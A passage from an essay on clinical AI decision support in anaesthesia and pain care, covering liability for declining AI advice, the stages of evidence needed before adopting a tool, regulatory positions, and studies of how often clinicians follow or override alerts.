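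Together, the proposals would protect both the physician who used a tool as intended and the physician who refused to use it. The extent of that protection depends on how the law is drafted. A narrow law could provide that refusing AI advice is not in itself negligent, and leave courts to decide whether the treatment the physician chose instead was reasonable. A broad law could block claims after any refusal, which might leave a patient injured by a careless override with nobody to sue. The narrow version is enough to protect the anaesthetist in the aneurysm operation. The AMA accepts that physicians bear some responsibility, and Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, describes an October framework that divides it among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which require one party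 to cover another's legal losses.

The other parties have their own interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Judgement or habit

Freedom to decline protects bad judgement as well as good. An anaesthetist who gives fluid for every low blood pressure, because a senior colleague did so twenty years ago, can dismiss a vasopressor recommendation as easily as one who has just seen the clamp come off. The two refusals may look identical in the software's log. Both physicians can say afterwards that they knew the patient, and a surgeon who operates on nearly every slipped disc can likewise claim to have known the patient's values.

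Such refusals may be becoming more harmful. In a JAMA viewpoint quoted by TechTarget, Emanuel and his co-authors predict that the gap between physicians and language models will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while its use erodes physicians' skills. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about loss of skill, particularly among doctors with ten years or less in practice. Physicians who lose the skill to judge a recommendation remain free to refuse it, but their refusal is then worth very little.

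Defenders can reply that hospitals already deal with bad judgement through case review, retraining and limits on what a doctor may do, none of which requires doctors to obey software. They can also argue that a faulty model everyone must follow harms patients in every hospital that bought it, while one anaesthetist's bad habit harms only that anaesthetist's patients. If nobody ever declines the model's advice, staff have few cases that would reveal the fault. The freedom to decline also doesn't have to be permanent. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's October framework for AI that performs clinical functions would let authority shift as the evidence changes.

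The point about how errors spread is the stronger half of this reply. Case review is a safeguard only if someone does it and can find out why the clinician declined. Hospitals could make that possible with little extra work. Once the patient is safe, the anaesthetist could enter the reason in a word or two, such as "clamp", "sensor" or "patient's choice", and a colleague could check a sample of cases against the record. A hospital could fairly expect a reason every time a physician declines a reminder of agreed care, such as a glucose check, but the physician has less to explain when declining a machine-learning prediction that no trial supports.

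### Evidence that would weaken the view

Override logs provide a simple first test of why anaesthetists decline recommendations. If bedside knowledge drives refusals, they should cluster around events such as clamp releases, position changes and blood draws, and anaesthetists with similar patients should refuse at similar rates. If one anaesthetist declines 5% of recommendations and a colleague doing the same operations declines 40%, habit is the more likely explanation for much of the difference.

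Reviewers could then compare what the software advised with what the anaesthetist did in each refusal, without knowing which was which. If they preferred the software's advice even where the anaesthetist had named a reason, that would seriously weaken the view. Patients' outcomes would be stronger evidence, and a hospital could compare them by randomising its theatres. Anaesthetists in some theatres would be free to decline as they wish, while those in the others would have to state a reason except in emergencies. If patients did better under the stricter rule, unrestricted freedom would be hard to defend.

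The argument from values should be tested in a trial in the pain clinic. Researchers could first record what matters to each patient with back pain, then let some patients decide with a physician alone and others with software that collects their priorities before making a recommendation. A year later, they could ask whether the choice had matched those priorities and whether the patient regretted it. If the patients who used the software did at least as well, physicians could no longer assume they are the better judges of what their patients want.

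## The case for demanding proof of patient benefit first

An anaesthetist who knew how often a tool was right could work out when to override it, but nobody knows this for most tools. Even that knowledge would not be enough, because advice that is right by the software's own measure may still leave the patient no better off. Some physicians and researchers therefore think it is too early to debate whether clinicians should follow a tool's advice, since they can only guess until the tool has been tried on patients and the outcomes counted.

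Developers usually have some evidence, but they often present early-stage evidence as if it came from a later stage. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026), a review from another specialty, sets out six stages of evidence. They range from an exploratory benchmark, through tests on old data, tests at other centres and live running, to evidence about patients, services or costs.

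### From old records to the ward

Opioids relieve pain after surgery, but in some patients they slow breathing so much that staff have to give naloxone or support the lungs. A hypothetical hospital does 10,000 operations a year, and 2% of its patients have such an emergency on the first night. Its engineers use two years of records, covering 20,000 patients and 400 emergencies, to train a model called the breathing score. At six in the evening, the model estimates each patient's risk for that night. If the risk is above 5%, the software recommends a continuous breathing monitor and half the usual opioid dose.

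The first test uses the same old records. The engineers train the model on 14,000 patients and test it on the other 6,000, of whom 120 had an emergency. It flags 600 people, including 84 of the 120. Its sensitivity, the share of emergencies it catches, is 70%, and its positive predictive value is 14%. Developers usually emphasise the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had an emergency scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The breathing score's AUC is 0.90. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when the event is rare, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right for 98% of these patients, compared with 91% for the score.

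The records contain a pattern, but it may not be useful. Nurses may have given extra oxygen to patients who were already drowsy at five o'clock, and the model may have learned to detect the extra oxygen. It would then warn staff about patients they are already watching. Testing the model on 6,000 held-back records does not reveal this problem, because the same nurses looked after those patients too.

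Testing the model on another hospital's patients, which researchers call external validation, might expose the problem. At a second hospital, where everyone gets oxygen after surgery, oxygen use doesn't help the model tell patients apart, and the AUC drops to 0.78. A good result there would have given some reassurance about a third hospital, but only as far as the third resembles the second.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the predicted percentages match what happens. Suppose the second hospital uses more nerve blocks and less opioid, so that only 1% of its patients have an emergency. The model still predicts 2% on average, and among patients whose predicted risk is 10%, only about 5 in 100 have one. Halving every prediction would fix most of this without changing the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But the 5% threshold depends on the percentages,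 so a patient whose real risk is 3% gets a prediction of 6% and half the usual painkiller. Engineers can rescale the model if they have local data. Even then, a well-calibrated risk only describes what happens under present care, and nobody has yet tried the monitor or the smaller dose.

Next the hospital can run the software silently, scoring each night's patients without showing anyone the results. This exposes practical problems. For example, nurses often enter the sleep apnoea questionnaire at eight, two hours after the model needs it. The engineers couldn't see this delay in the old records because every field was full by the time they opened them. The hospital also learns that it should expect about four flags on each operating day but has only three monitors. Silent running is the last good chance to measure the positive predictive value, because once staff start treating flagged patients,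 they will prevent some of the predicted emergencies.

Then a few clinicians use the score on real patients. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers these first small studies. Researchers who follow it describe who used the system and how, how often users went against it, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. With 60 flagged patients, the hospital might discover that some nurses read a risk of 8% as reassuringly low, or that the doctor on call overnight gives the other half of the dose when a patient is in pain. The hospital could not learn whether the score prevents emergencies, because only about eight of those 60 patients would have had one without the score.

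### The trial itself

That takes a randomised trial. One design scores everybody but shows the advice for only a random half of the patients above the threshold. This is ethical only while nobody knows whether acting on the advice helps, which is a reason to hold the trial before the hospital gets used to the tool. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

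Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the emergency rates without and with the advice. The 7.84 reflects the usual conventions of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Suppose the monitor and the smaller dose prevent a quarter of the emergencies among flagged patients, reducing the rate from 14% to 10.5%. The trial would need about 1,370 patients per group. Randomising every surgical patient would take about 46,000 in total, because most have little risk to reduce, which dilutes the average effect.

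The trial should measure pain as well as emergencies. Of every 100 flagged patients, 86 would not have had an emergency, but they also get half the usual dose. If they spend the night in serious pain, the hospital may have made its patients worse off even though it reduced emergencies. The old records and the silent running could not have shown this, because those patients had their normal dose. The first live tests could give only a hint of it, because they had just 60 flagged patients and no comparison group.

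Even a successful trial may not show whether the model was needed, because it tests the model, the monitor and the smaller dose together. Perhaps monitoring everyone over 75 and everyone with sleep apnoea would work just as well without a model, but researchers would need a third group to find out. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. These items help readers see what was tested and recognise a weak trial, though they can't fix its flaws. Researchers should report which version of the software they used, how they dealt with missing or poor inputs, how its output fed into clinicians' decisions and what mistakes it made.

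Someone has to keep monitoring the tool after release, because the hospital may switch to a new opioid or start operating on sicker people. If the score works, the emergency rate among flagged patients falls to 10.5%, and the model appears to overestimate their risk. If an engineer then retrains it on the new records, it will underestimate that risk, because the lower rate reflects the staff's efforts to protect these patients. Monitoring can show that a tool has stopped working, but it is a poor way to find out whether the tool ever worked, because it lacks a comparison group.

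### How far existing tools have got

Few tools had advanced far in testing by August 2023. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024), whose search ended that month, found 103 studies of machine-learning models for surgical patients. Of these, 76 used existing data and checked the model only within the same dataset. Another 13 used existing data with an external check, and 12 collected new data without one. Only one study had the features of a randomised trial, and it was unblinded and had 68 patients.

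The team also applied PROBAST, a tool for judging how far to trust a prediction study. It covers how the researchers chose the patients, predictors and outcome, and how they analysed the data. The team rated 90 per cent of the studies at high or unclear risk of bias. Common faults included incomplete performance figures, vague checks for overfitting (learning quirks of one dataset) and too few events for the number of predictors. The breathing score would have this last fault if its engineers had fed 200 data items per patient into a model with 280 emergencies to learn from. Deaths are even rarer in many operations. Arina and colleagues found that 19 of 21 studies that predicted mortality either gave no performance measures beyond the AUC or had weak results on them, such as low sensitivity.

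A bad PROBAST rating means that readers can't rely on the published figure. The model may still be good even if the paper was carelessly done, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model has only the paper to judge it by.

Later reviews are a little more encouraging, mainly about the early steps. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (2026) finds that tools used before an operation are more mature than those used during or after it, because they draw on larger datasets and are validated more often. Most studies still measured how well a model predicts, and few looked at what clinicians did with the prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients* (2026) concludes that the findings do not justify routine, uncritical use of any of the models it covers across general surgical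 populations. Loading Dose AI's clinician newsletter *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (November 2026) describes a narrative review that graded ten uses of AI by the evidence behind each and found only two ready for cautious use.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026), however, cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which algorithm-driven management was associated with better clinical outcomes across several randomised trials. Such trials are the right kind of evidence, and these show that developers can meet the demand for them. But "algorithm-driven" can describe a fixed protocol for giving fluids as well as a model that learned from data. Success for one algorithm is also weak evidence that another will work, just as a good trial of one blood pressure drug does not justify licensing another.

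### What clinicians ask for

Anaesthetists seem to want both AI tools and evidence for them, but they don't seem to insist on getting the evidence first. In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 510 people, mostly European doctors. Lack of validation studies made 64.9% of them sceptical, yet 94.7% were willing to use an AI decision support system. Both figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed. Past disappointment with digital tools was a more common reason for scepticism (77.3%) than missing studies.

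Most respondents (68.4%) also said they would refuse a system whose rule they could not transparently reproduce. Among people who had already used AI at work, the odds of refusing were about 0.4 times those of the rest. This could mean that experience calms unreasonable fears, or equally that people stop asking how a tool works once they are used to it. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but 81.4% of respondents feared that clinicians would come to accept recommendations without reflection.

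The answers are also old. Theilen and colleagues published their survey in July 2026 but collected the data between January and July 2023, and only two respondents mentioned having encountered language models. The completed questionnaires amount to 1.3% of the 38,965 emails delivered, and some respondents came through social media instead. A 2021 survey of American anaesthesiologists by Estrada Alamo and colleagues had a slightly higher response rate of 4%. People who complete a long questionnaire about AI probably feel more strongly about it, for or against, than people who don't respond.

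Bhimbha, Motghare and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative and Pain Care*, received answers from 48.1% of the 800 anaesthesiologists they reached in six cities in Gujarat, India. Only 16.9% named limited validation studies as a barrier to adoption, while 84.4% named lack of knowledge or training. The first figure may be low because many of the doctors did not know to expect validation studies, rather than because they did not care about evidence. Of the respondents, 75.8% had never read an article about AI, and among those who had, the most common difficulty was judging whether the tool was clinically useful.

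American physicians in the AMA's survey wanted regulators to settle liability more than anything else. These surveys cannot establish how much evidence is enough, because doctors feeling ready for a tool does not make it safe. But they suggest that clinicians will not insist on trials themselves, so any such demand will have to come from a regulator, a hospital or a payer.

### What the authorities require

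No American authority requires proof of patient benefit first. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) addresses the earlier question of whether a program is a medical device at all. Software is not a device if it meets four criteria, the fourth of which is that a clinician can independently review the basis of the advice and so need not rely mainly on it. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and which patients the data came from. The clinician should also be told what information is missing for each new patient. One of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites but fails the fourth criterion because the user can't tell which inputs it considered, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables drove the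 recommendation.

Urgent advice automatically fails the fourth criterion, however well documented it is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the previous version, from 2022, covered urgency under the third criterion, and that moving it does not change the agency's overall approach. The FDA has still not defined "time-critical", but the breathing score would probably count as a device. The agency would leave alone a program that predicts future heart trouble from a few routine facts about the patient, but not the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

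Being able to review the basis for advice is useful, but it doesn't establish that the advice helps patients. A pain physician could read all of the breathing score's documentation and still not know whether half doses do more good than harm. Regulation as a medical device does not guarantee that knowledge either. The Hypotension Prediction Index went on sale before any outcome trial, and *Intraoperative hypotension prediction* (Mukkamala, Schnetz and Khanna, 2025) still found no convincing proof that predicting low pressure improves clinical outcomes. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the January changes to let more products reach the market without review. Well-explained advice for decisions that aren't urgent is the most likely to avoid review, so the physician's own reading may be the only check on much of the software for chronic pain.

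The AMA asks for more but cannot compel anyone to comply. Under a June 2026 policy, described in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, it will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating, validating and explaining decision support. It also wants AI clinical review tools audited every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Its October framework for AI that performs clinical functions comes closest to demanding proof. In Kallur's summary, a hospital should ask what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who answers for the result. The evidence should be stronger where failure would be worse. "Clinical benefit" is to be evaluated along with performance and safety, but the summary includes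 no requirement for a randomised trial. The framework fits well with the AMA's November call to protect physicians who decline AI advice, since there is little reason to make physicians follow a tool that has not been shown to do its job.

The federal government is moving in the opposite direction, at least in emphasis. On 13 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, published a non-binding roadmap for what the administration calls clinical super intelligence. According to the National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), the roadmap's standard is "better than today". It puts considerable weight on monitoring after release and may support early adoption even where some risks remain. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* adds that CMS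 wants developers to report performance openly and hospitals to adopt the technology in stages.

"Better than today" is a sensible standard, but taken literally it is demanding, because it requires comparing how patients do with and without the breathing score. The evidence that CMS cites is weaker than such a comparison. Loading Dose AI notes that this evidence relies on benchmarks and simulated cases, which rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of evidence.

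CMS also wants the FDA to judge some AI devices by competence, much as hospitals judge doctors. New anaesthetists pass examinations and work under supervision before working alone, and nobody runs a randomised trial of each one. For a general system that reasons across many problems, an examination followed by supervised practice may be the only workable test, since no trial could cover everything it might advise. But the breathing score gives one kind of advice for one kind of patient, which makes it far more like a drug than a doctor. Most of the tools now in theatres and pain clinics resemble the score.

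### Trials are slow

An obvious objection is that the software may change before a trial ends. Planning, approval, recruitment and analysis can easily take three years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model twice and the result describes a product that nobody sells. Waiting can also harm patients. If the breathing score really does prevent a quarter of emergencies among flagged patients, each year of delay means 35 avoidable emergencies at the hospital. Officials feel this pressure too. Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* quotes one who does not want "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting", only what is needed to show that the technology works and does no harm.

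But the same hospital would flag about 1,000 patients a year, and 860 of them would get half the usual dose unnecessarily. Whether preventing 35 emergencies justifies this depends on how much extra pain those patients suffer, which nobody has measured. Adopting the tool early seems humane only to someone who already believes it works.

Much of the delay is also avoidable. Five hospitals of this size would see enough flagged patients for the trial in about seven months if everyone eligible took part, and the outcome is known overnight. A hospital that can't install the software everywhere at once could choose at random which wards get it first and compare them with the wards still waiting. Large trials of theatre software have been done before. A decade ago, McCormick and colleagues' trial of a simple alert had results for some 19,000 patients. The delay is harder to avoid in chronic pain,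 where the outcome itself can take six months to appear, and faster software can't shorten that wait.

Not every update requires a new trial. If a developer corrects the breathing score's calibration without changing the advice, a few weeks of running the new version without showing clinicians its output should be enough. If the new version flags a different group of patients or advises a different dose, the old trial no longer covers it. Many updates will fall somewhere between these examples, so a hospital would do well to agree with the developer beforehand which changes call for which test.

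The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, raises a more awkward objection to this view. It became standard in anaesthesia without proof that it saves lives. In 1993 Moller and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in 20,802 patients. Staff detected far more episodes of low oxygen with the device, but the trial did not show fewer deaths or complications after surgery overall. Hardly any anaesthetist would now work without one. If anaesthetists had required proof of better outcomes first, they would not have adopted it, and most people in the field would call that a mistake.

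The best reply is that the oximeter reports a measurement and leaves the treatment to the anaesthetist, whereas the breathing score recommends a treatment that can itself cause harm. That difference is real, but relying on it gives up part of the original position, because the proof required then depends on what the clinician is supposed to do next. If an untested breathing score flags a patient, a nurse can spend a minute counting the patient's breaths without a trial to justify it, but halving the dose because of the same flag does need a trial.

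## How often clinicians follow or override recommendations

Between July 2019 and January 2023, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested its Anesthesiology Control Tower in a randomised trial called TECTONICS. Staff in this remote monitoring room used a modified AlertWatch display to watch patients during surgery and send advice to their anaesthetists. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 71,927 operations. Anaesthetists followed about half of the advice in a sample that the researchers checked. Patients did no better with the tower's support than without it.

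### Advice from another room

The tower needed at least a senior anaesthetist and a research coordinator, and up to five people could work there at once. The staff used machine-learning forecasts to help identify riskier patients, reviewed the anaesthetic plan and sent the theatre a summary of precautions and relevant protocols. They also checked the software's alerts, silenced the ones they thought unimportant and passed on the rest by secure message or telephone. A separate trial, Periop ORACLE, tested whether machine-learning forecasts improve clinicians' own predictions.

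In TECTONICS, the software flagged problems, but colleagues in the tower decided whether to mention them and what to recommend. The tower's pilot trial gives an idea of how much they filtered out. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software raised 107,376 alerts in about the last nine months of the pilot. Over the same period, tower staff contacted the theatre in 759 of the 7,172 operations assigned to receive advice. An anaesthetist who got every alert directly would probably have followed a much smaller share of the alerts than of the staff's advice.

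TECTONICS randomly assigned each operating room, each day, to tower support or usual care. Tower staff also monitored the usual-care rooms but contacted them only if a patient seemed to be in imminent danger. Staff sent recommendations from a case review in 27% of the supported operations and made contact about an alert in 6.5%. In usual-care rooms, both figures were below 1%.

Most of the alerts clinicians passed on concerned routine care. Of 1,932 supported patients whose alerts or other problems led to a call or message, 852 had an issue with blood glucose, 502 with temperature, 254 with antibiotics and only 103 with low blood pressure.

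To measure adherence, the researchers reviewed a random sample of the contacts. They judged that the advice was actionable in 69% of cases and that the anaesthetist had followed it in 51% (95% confidence interval 41 to 61). The widths of the intervals suggest that both percentages come from the same hundred or so contacts. If so, anaesthetists followed about three-quarters of the actionable advice, and much of the advice they did not follow was not actionable.

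Other measurements of the same tower gave different results. In an earlier substudy, observers watched the theatre and the tower at the same time and put adherence at 42%. In the pilot, tower staff logged that their message had changed the patient's management in 634 of the 791 cases they considered significant (80%). The log covers only the more important issues, which anaesthetists may well take more seriously. The staff who gave the advice also judged whether it had changed management, although they could not see into the theatre.

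### What partial adherence does to a trial

King and colleagues analysed the trial by intention to treat, comparing patients by assigned group whether or not anyone contacted the theatre or followed the advice. The delirium figures cover only intensive care patients whom staff assessed for delirium.

| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
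| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

These results look conclusive, but most patients in the supported group received no advice. An illustration with partly invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose advice reached 27% of patients, anaesthetists followed half of it, and following it cut a patient's risk of kidney injury by a fifth. Only 13.5% of the group would benefit, and the rate for the whole group would fall by

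0.27 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

That would take kidney injury from 7.1% to 6.9%. The confidence interval runs from an 8% reduction to a 6% increase, so a benefit of this size remains possible. Detecting it would take about 278,000 patients in each group (by the formula used earlier for the breathing score), nearly eight times as many as TECTONICS had.

The illustration assumes that the tower's staff chose patients of average risk, but they favoured sicker ones. If those patients had twice the average risk of kidney injury, the rate for the whole group would fall by 5.4%, which is still inside the interval. The trial did rule out a fall of more than 8%, the edge of the interval, but for the group's rate to fall that far, following the advice would have had to cut an average patient's risk by about 59%, far more than could be expected from a message about glucose or temperature.

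TECTONICS is therefore good evidence that a similar hospital should not expect fewer deaths or complications from paying for a tower service. It is much weaker evidence about whether an anaesthetist should follow a sensible recommendation from the tower.

Low adherence may not be the main reason for the result. Usual-care patients may have benefited indirectly from the tower, since a large share of the anaesthesia staff took turns working in it and the same anaesthetist might have a supported room one day and an unsupported one the next. An anaesthetist who receives three messages about checking glucose will probably start checking it for every patient. The hospital's anaesthetists also specialised in particular kinds of surgery, and its preoperative clinic had already seen roughly 90% of patients, so a second team may have had few problems left to catch.

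The researchers also compared patients whose theatres had received recommendations with similar patients under usual care, which avoids the dilution. They found no benefit. Deaths were more common among the patients chosen for review, probably because tower staff could recognise very sick patients from details that the matching did not include. The comparison is therefore too biased to show whether the recommendations helped.

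### Treatment that would have happened anyway

Anaesthetists may be more willing to act on an alert that gives a likely cause. Newer software for the Hypotension Prediction Index, a score that warns of falling blood pressure, shows the most likely mechanism with the alarm, such as too little fluid or widened blood vessels. Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance*, tested these "Smart Alerts" in 122 adults having moderate- to high-risk surgery at several hospitals. Notifications led to a timely response that fitted the study's treatment algorithm 77.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 74.5 to 79.6).

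That compliance rate is high, especially since about half of the alerts went untreated in an earlier Cleveland trial of the same index. But the hospitals had chosen to take part in a study of compliance, and being in such a study is likely to raise compliance. Patients spent a median of only 2.9 minutes below 65 mmHg, but every patient in the new study had the Smart Alerts, so there was no control group to show whether the alerts were responsible.

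A control group matters even for measuring adherence, because anaesthetists treat low blood pressure without being told to. The "triple low" trial shows how often this can happen. A triple low combines low blood pressure, a low bispectral index and a low concentration of anaesthetic gas, and it may indicate that a patient is unusually sensitive to anaesthesia. In *Triple-low Alerts Do Not Reduce Mortality* (Sessler et al., 2019), a computer monitored patients for this combination and randomised them when it appeared. For half of the 7,569 patients, the anaesthetist received a message to consider supporting the circulation. The trial defined a helpful response as giving a vasopressor within five minutes or cutting the anaesthetic gas by a fifth within fifteen.

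Anaesthetists responded in 51% of patients with an alert and took the same actions in 47% of patients without one. The 51% adherence rate therefore overstates the alert's effect, because the alert seems to have changed treatment in only about four patients in every hundred. So small a change was unlikely to reduce deaths within 90 days, and they did not fall (8.3% with alerts and 7.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance). After adjustment, patients whose anaesthetists responded survived no better than the rest, which suggests that higher adherence would not have reduced deaths either.

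*Efficacy of supplemental alarm for critically low intraoperative blood pressure* (Mathias, 2015) summarises a trial that randomised 1,598 patients to an extra alert for severe hypotension and 1,567 to no extra alert. Blood pressure returned to normal in a median of one minute in both groups, presumably because the anaesthetists had already noticed the hypotension.

The 51% in TECTONICS has no such comparison, so the tower probably had less influence than the figure implies. In the TECTONICS pilot, among patients with diabetes who should have had a glucose measurement during surgery, 68.7% got one with tower support and 63.8% got one without it. The tower increased testing, but most of these patients would have had the test anyway. There was also no reduction in high blood sugar afterwards.

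### Agreement with advice that nobody saw

Some of the most impressive percentages in this field come from concordance studies, in which clinicians never saw the software's advice.

In *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a system called ZW-AA-001 on the records of 1,008 patients from six Chinese hospitals. The affiliations on the paper include the company that developed the system. The software tracks blood pressure, heart rate and the bispectral index, and advises on propofol and four cardiovascular drugs. The team counted a match when the software and the anaesthetist made the same kind of decision within a five-minute window, and overall agreement was 73.3%.

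Propofol accounts for most of that agreement, and a match on propofol required only that the anaesthetist and the system both changed the dose. In 1,717 of the 5,463 propofol matches, one raised the dose while the other lowered it. If these cases count as disagreements, overall agreement falls to about 53%. Without propofol, it is 26.3%.

The software and the anaesthetists differed most on urapidil, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The software recommended it 1,509 times, and anaesthetists gave it 460 times. One trigger for the recommendation was a systolic pressure (the upper number) above 130 mmHg, which is usual for many people with hypertension. If the hospitals had switched the system on, anaesthetists would have received about one prompt per patient to give urapidil when they had seen no need for it.

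Chen and colleagues suggest that the software may be more proactive, and that anaesthetists tolerate pressures that should be treated under the guidelines. This is possible, but the team deliberately did not ask experts to review the disagreements, so the study does not show who was right. The percentage also depends heavily on what the researchers counted. They left out the long stretches in which neither the software nor the anaesthetists did anything, and including them would have raised agreement.

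Duarte-Medrano and colleagues found that ChatGPT chose the same broad type of anaesthetic as the anaesthetist for 84.6% of 1,965 patients. Among the larger specialties, disagreement was lowest in general surgery, at 7.6%. It reached 28.6% in both proctology and vascular surgery, although the vascular figure represents only ten of 35 patients.

The 84.6% agreement is less impressive if one technique dominates. If the anaesthetists and the model each picked at random, with general anaesthesia for 80% of patients and regional for the rest, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

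Many of the disagreements in orthopaedics concerned keyhole surgery on the shoulder, where the model often recommended a nerve block and the anaesthetist gave a general anaesthetic. The block may have been better for some of these patients, since it can reduce the need for opioids. Others may have refused to be awake, or had an anaesthetist who rarely does that block.

### When most overrides are correct

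A high override rate can occur even when the software and the clinician both perform well. Suppose a program checks 1,000 short windows of time during surgery, and blood pressure is about to fall in 50 of them. The program gives a warning in 90% of those 50 windows (its sensitivity) and no warning in 90% of the other 950 (its specificity). It therefore gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so a clinician who overrode only the false warnings would still override 68% of the total.

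- Pressure is about to fall in 50 windows, and the program warns of 45 of them.
- Pressure is stable in 950 windows, and the program gives a false warning in 95 of them.

That makes 140 alerts, of which 95 are false. The positive predictive value is 32%, and an anaesthetist with perfect foresight would override 68% of the alerts. False alerts outnumber true ones because far more windows are without a fall than with one. In sicker patients, with falls in 20% of windows, the same program would give 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the ideal override rate would be 31%. Because the ideal rate depends on how common falls are, a single override target for all of a hospital's theatres will be wrong for most of them.

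The override rate also doesn't measure skill. An anaesthetist who overrode exactly the 95 false alerts and acted on the other 45 would have an override rate of 68%. A colleague who dismissed 95 alerts at random would have the same rate, but would ignore about 31 real warnings and treat about 31 patients unnecessarily.

Real anaesthetists are somewhere between these two, and for some alerts they have no other information to judge by. Whether to treat then depends on the benefits and harms of treatment. If treatment always prevents the fall in blood pressure, treating all 140 alerts prevents 45 episodes but means 95 unnecessary treatments. That is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing one episode is more than about twice the harm of one unnecessary treatment. A small dose of vasopressor might be worthwhile in one patient but not in another with heart disease. Checking the monitor again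 takes almost no effort, so it may be worthwhile even though two in three alerts are wrong.

### Drug warnings

Hospitals have counted overrides longest in drug ordering, where rule-based software warns about allergies, interactions and doses. Anaesthesia has largely gone without these warnings. On a ward, the software can show a warning after a doctor orders a drug and before a nurse gives it. In theatre, one person usually chooses, draws up and injects the drug before recording it, so a warning at that point would come too late to prevent the injection.

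*Development of a Perioperative Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Nanji, Garabedian and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool developed at Massachusetts General Hospital, meant to warn anaesthetists of medication errors before they inject a drug. Members of the team had earlier observed 277 operations and found an error or a drug-related injury in 5.3% of more than 3,600 drug administrations. With the new tool, the anaesthetist scans the syringe's barcode just before the injection. Clinicians who saw the early designs disliked "hard stops" that force a particular action, so every alert has a button to reject the suggestion, and anyone who presses it must choose or enter a reason.

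*Preventing Perioperative Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (Nanji, 2022) reports a randomised test of the tool with 40 anaesthesia clinicians. Those using the tool completed their tasks about 20% faster than colleagues using the standard record system, and controlled blood pressure more tightly. However, the patients were simulated, and clinicians who know that a moderator is recording them probably read alerts more carefully than usual, so the results can't be used to estimate the override rate in a busy theatre.

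The nearest substitute is a 2018 study of hospital inpatients led by Nanji and summarised by Becker's Hospital Review. Clinicians at a large teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of drug alerts, and the researchers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate. But when the software suggested a different drug or dose because of poor kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were judged appropriate.

Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interaction warnings alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. Agreement between reviewers within the studies was excellent (kappa 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), so the variation must come mostly from differences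 in the alerts, the hospitals and the criteria each team used. A figure from one hospital therefore can't be used to judge another.

Many patients have an "allergy" to morphine on record because it once made them sick, so anyone who treats pain in hospital will see opioid allergy alerts that deserve to be overridden. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) studied 342,338 opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Prescribers overrode a growing share, reaching 89.7% in the final year. In 38.2% of cases, the recorded reaction was one that did not involve the immune system, such as stomach upset.

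More recent figures suggest the problem persists. *Allergy alerting and overrides for opioid analogues across two health systems* reports that prescribers overrode 71.8% of the alerts, and that only 29.3% of the overridden alerts concerned a true immune reaction. Its proposed changes would turn nearly half of the alerts into notes that don't interrupt the prescriber.

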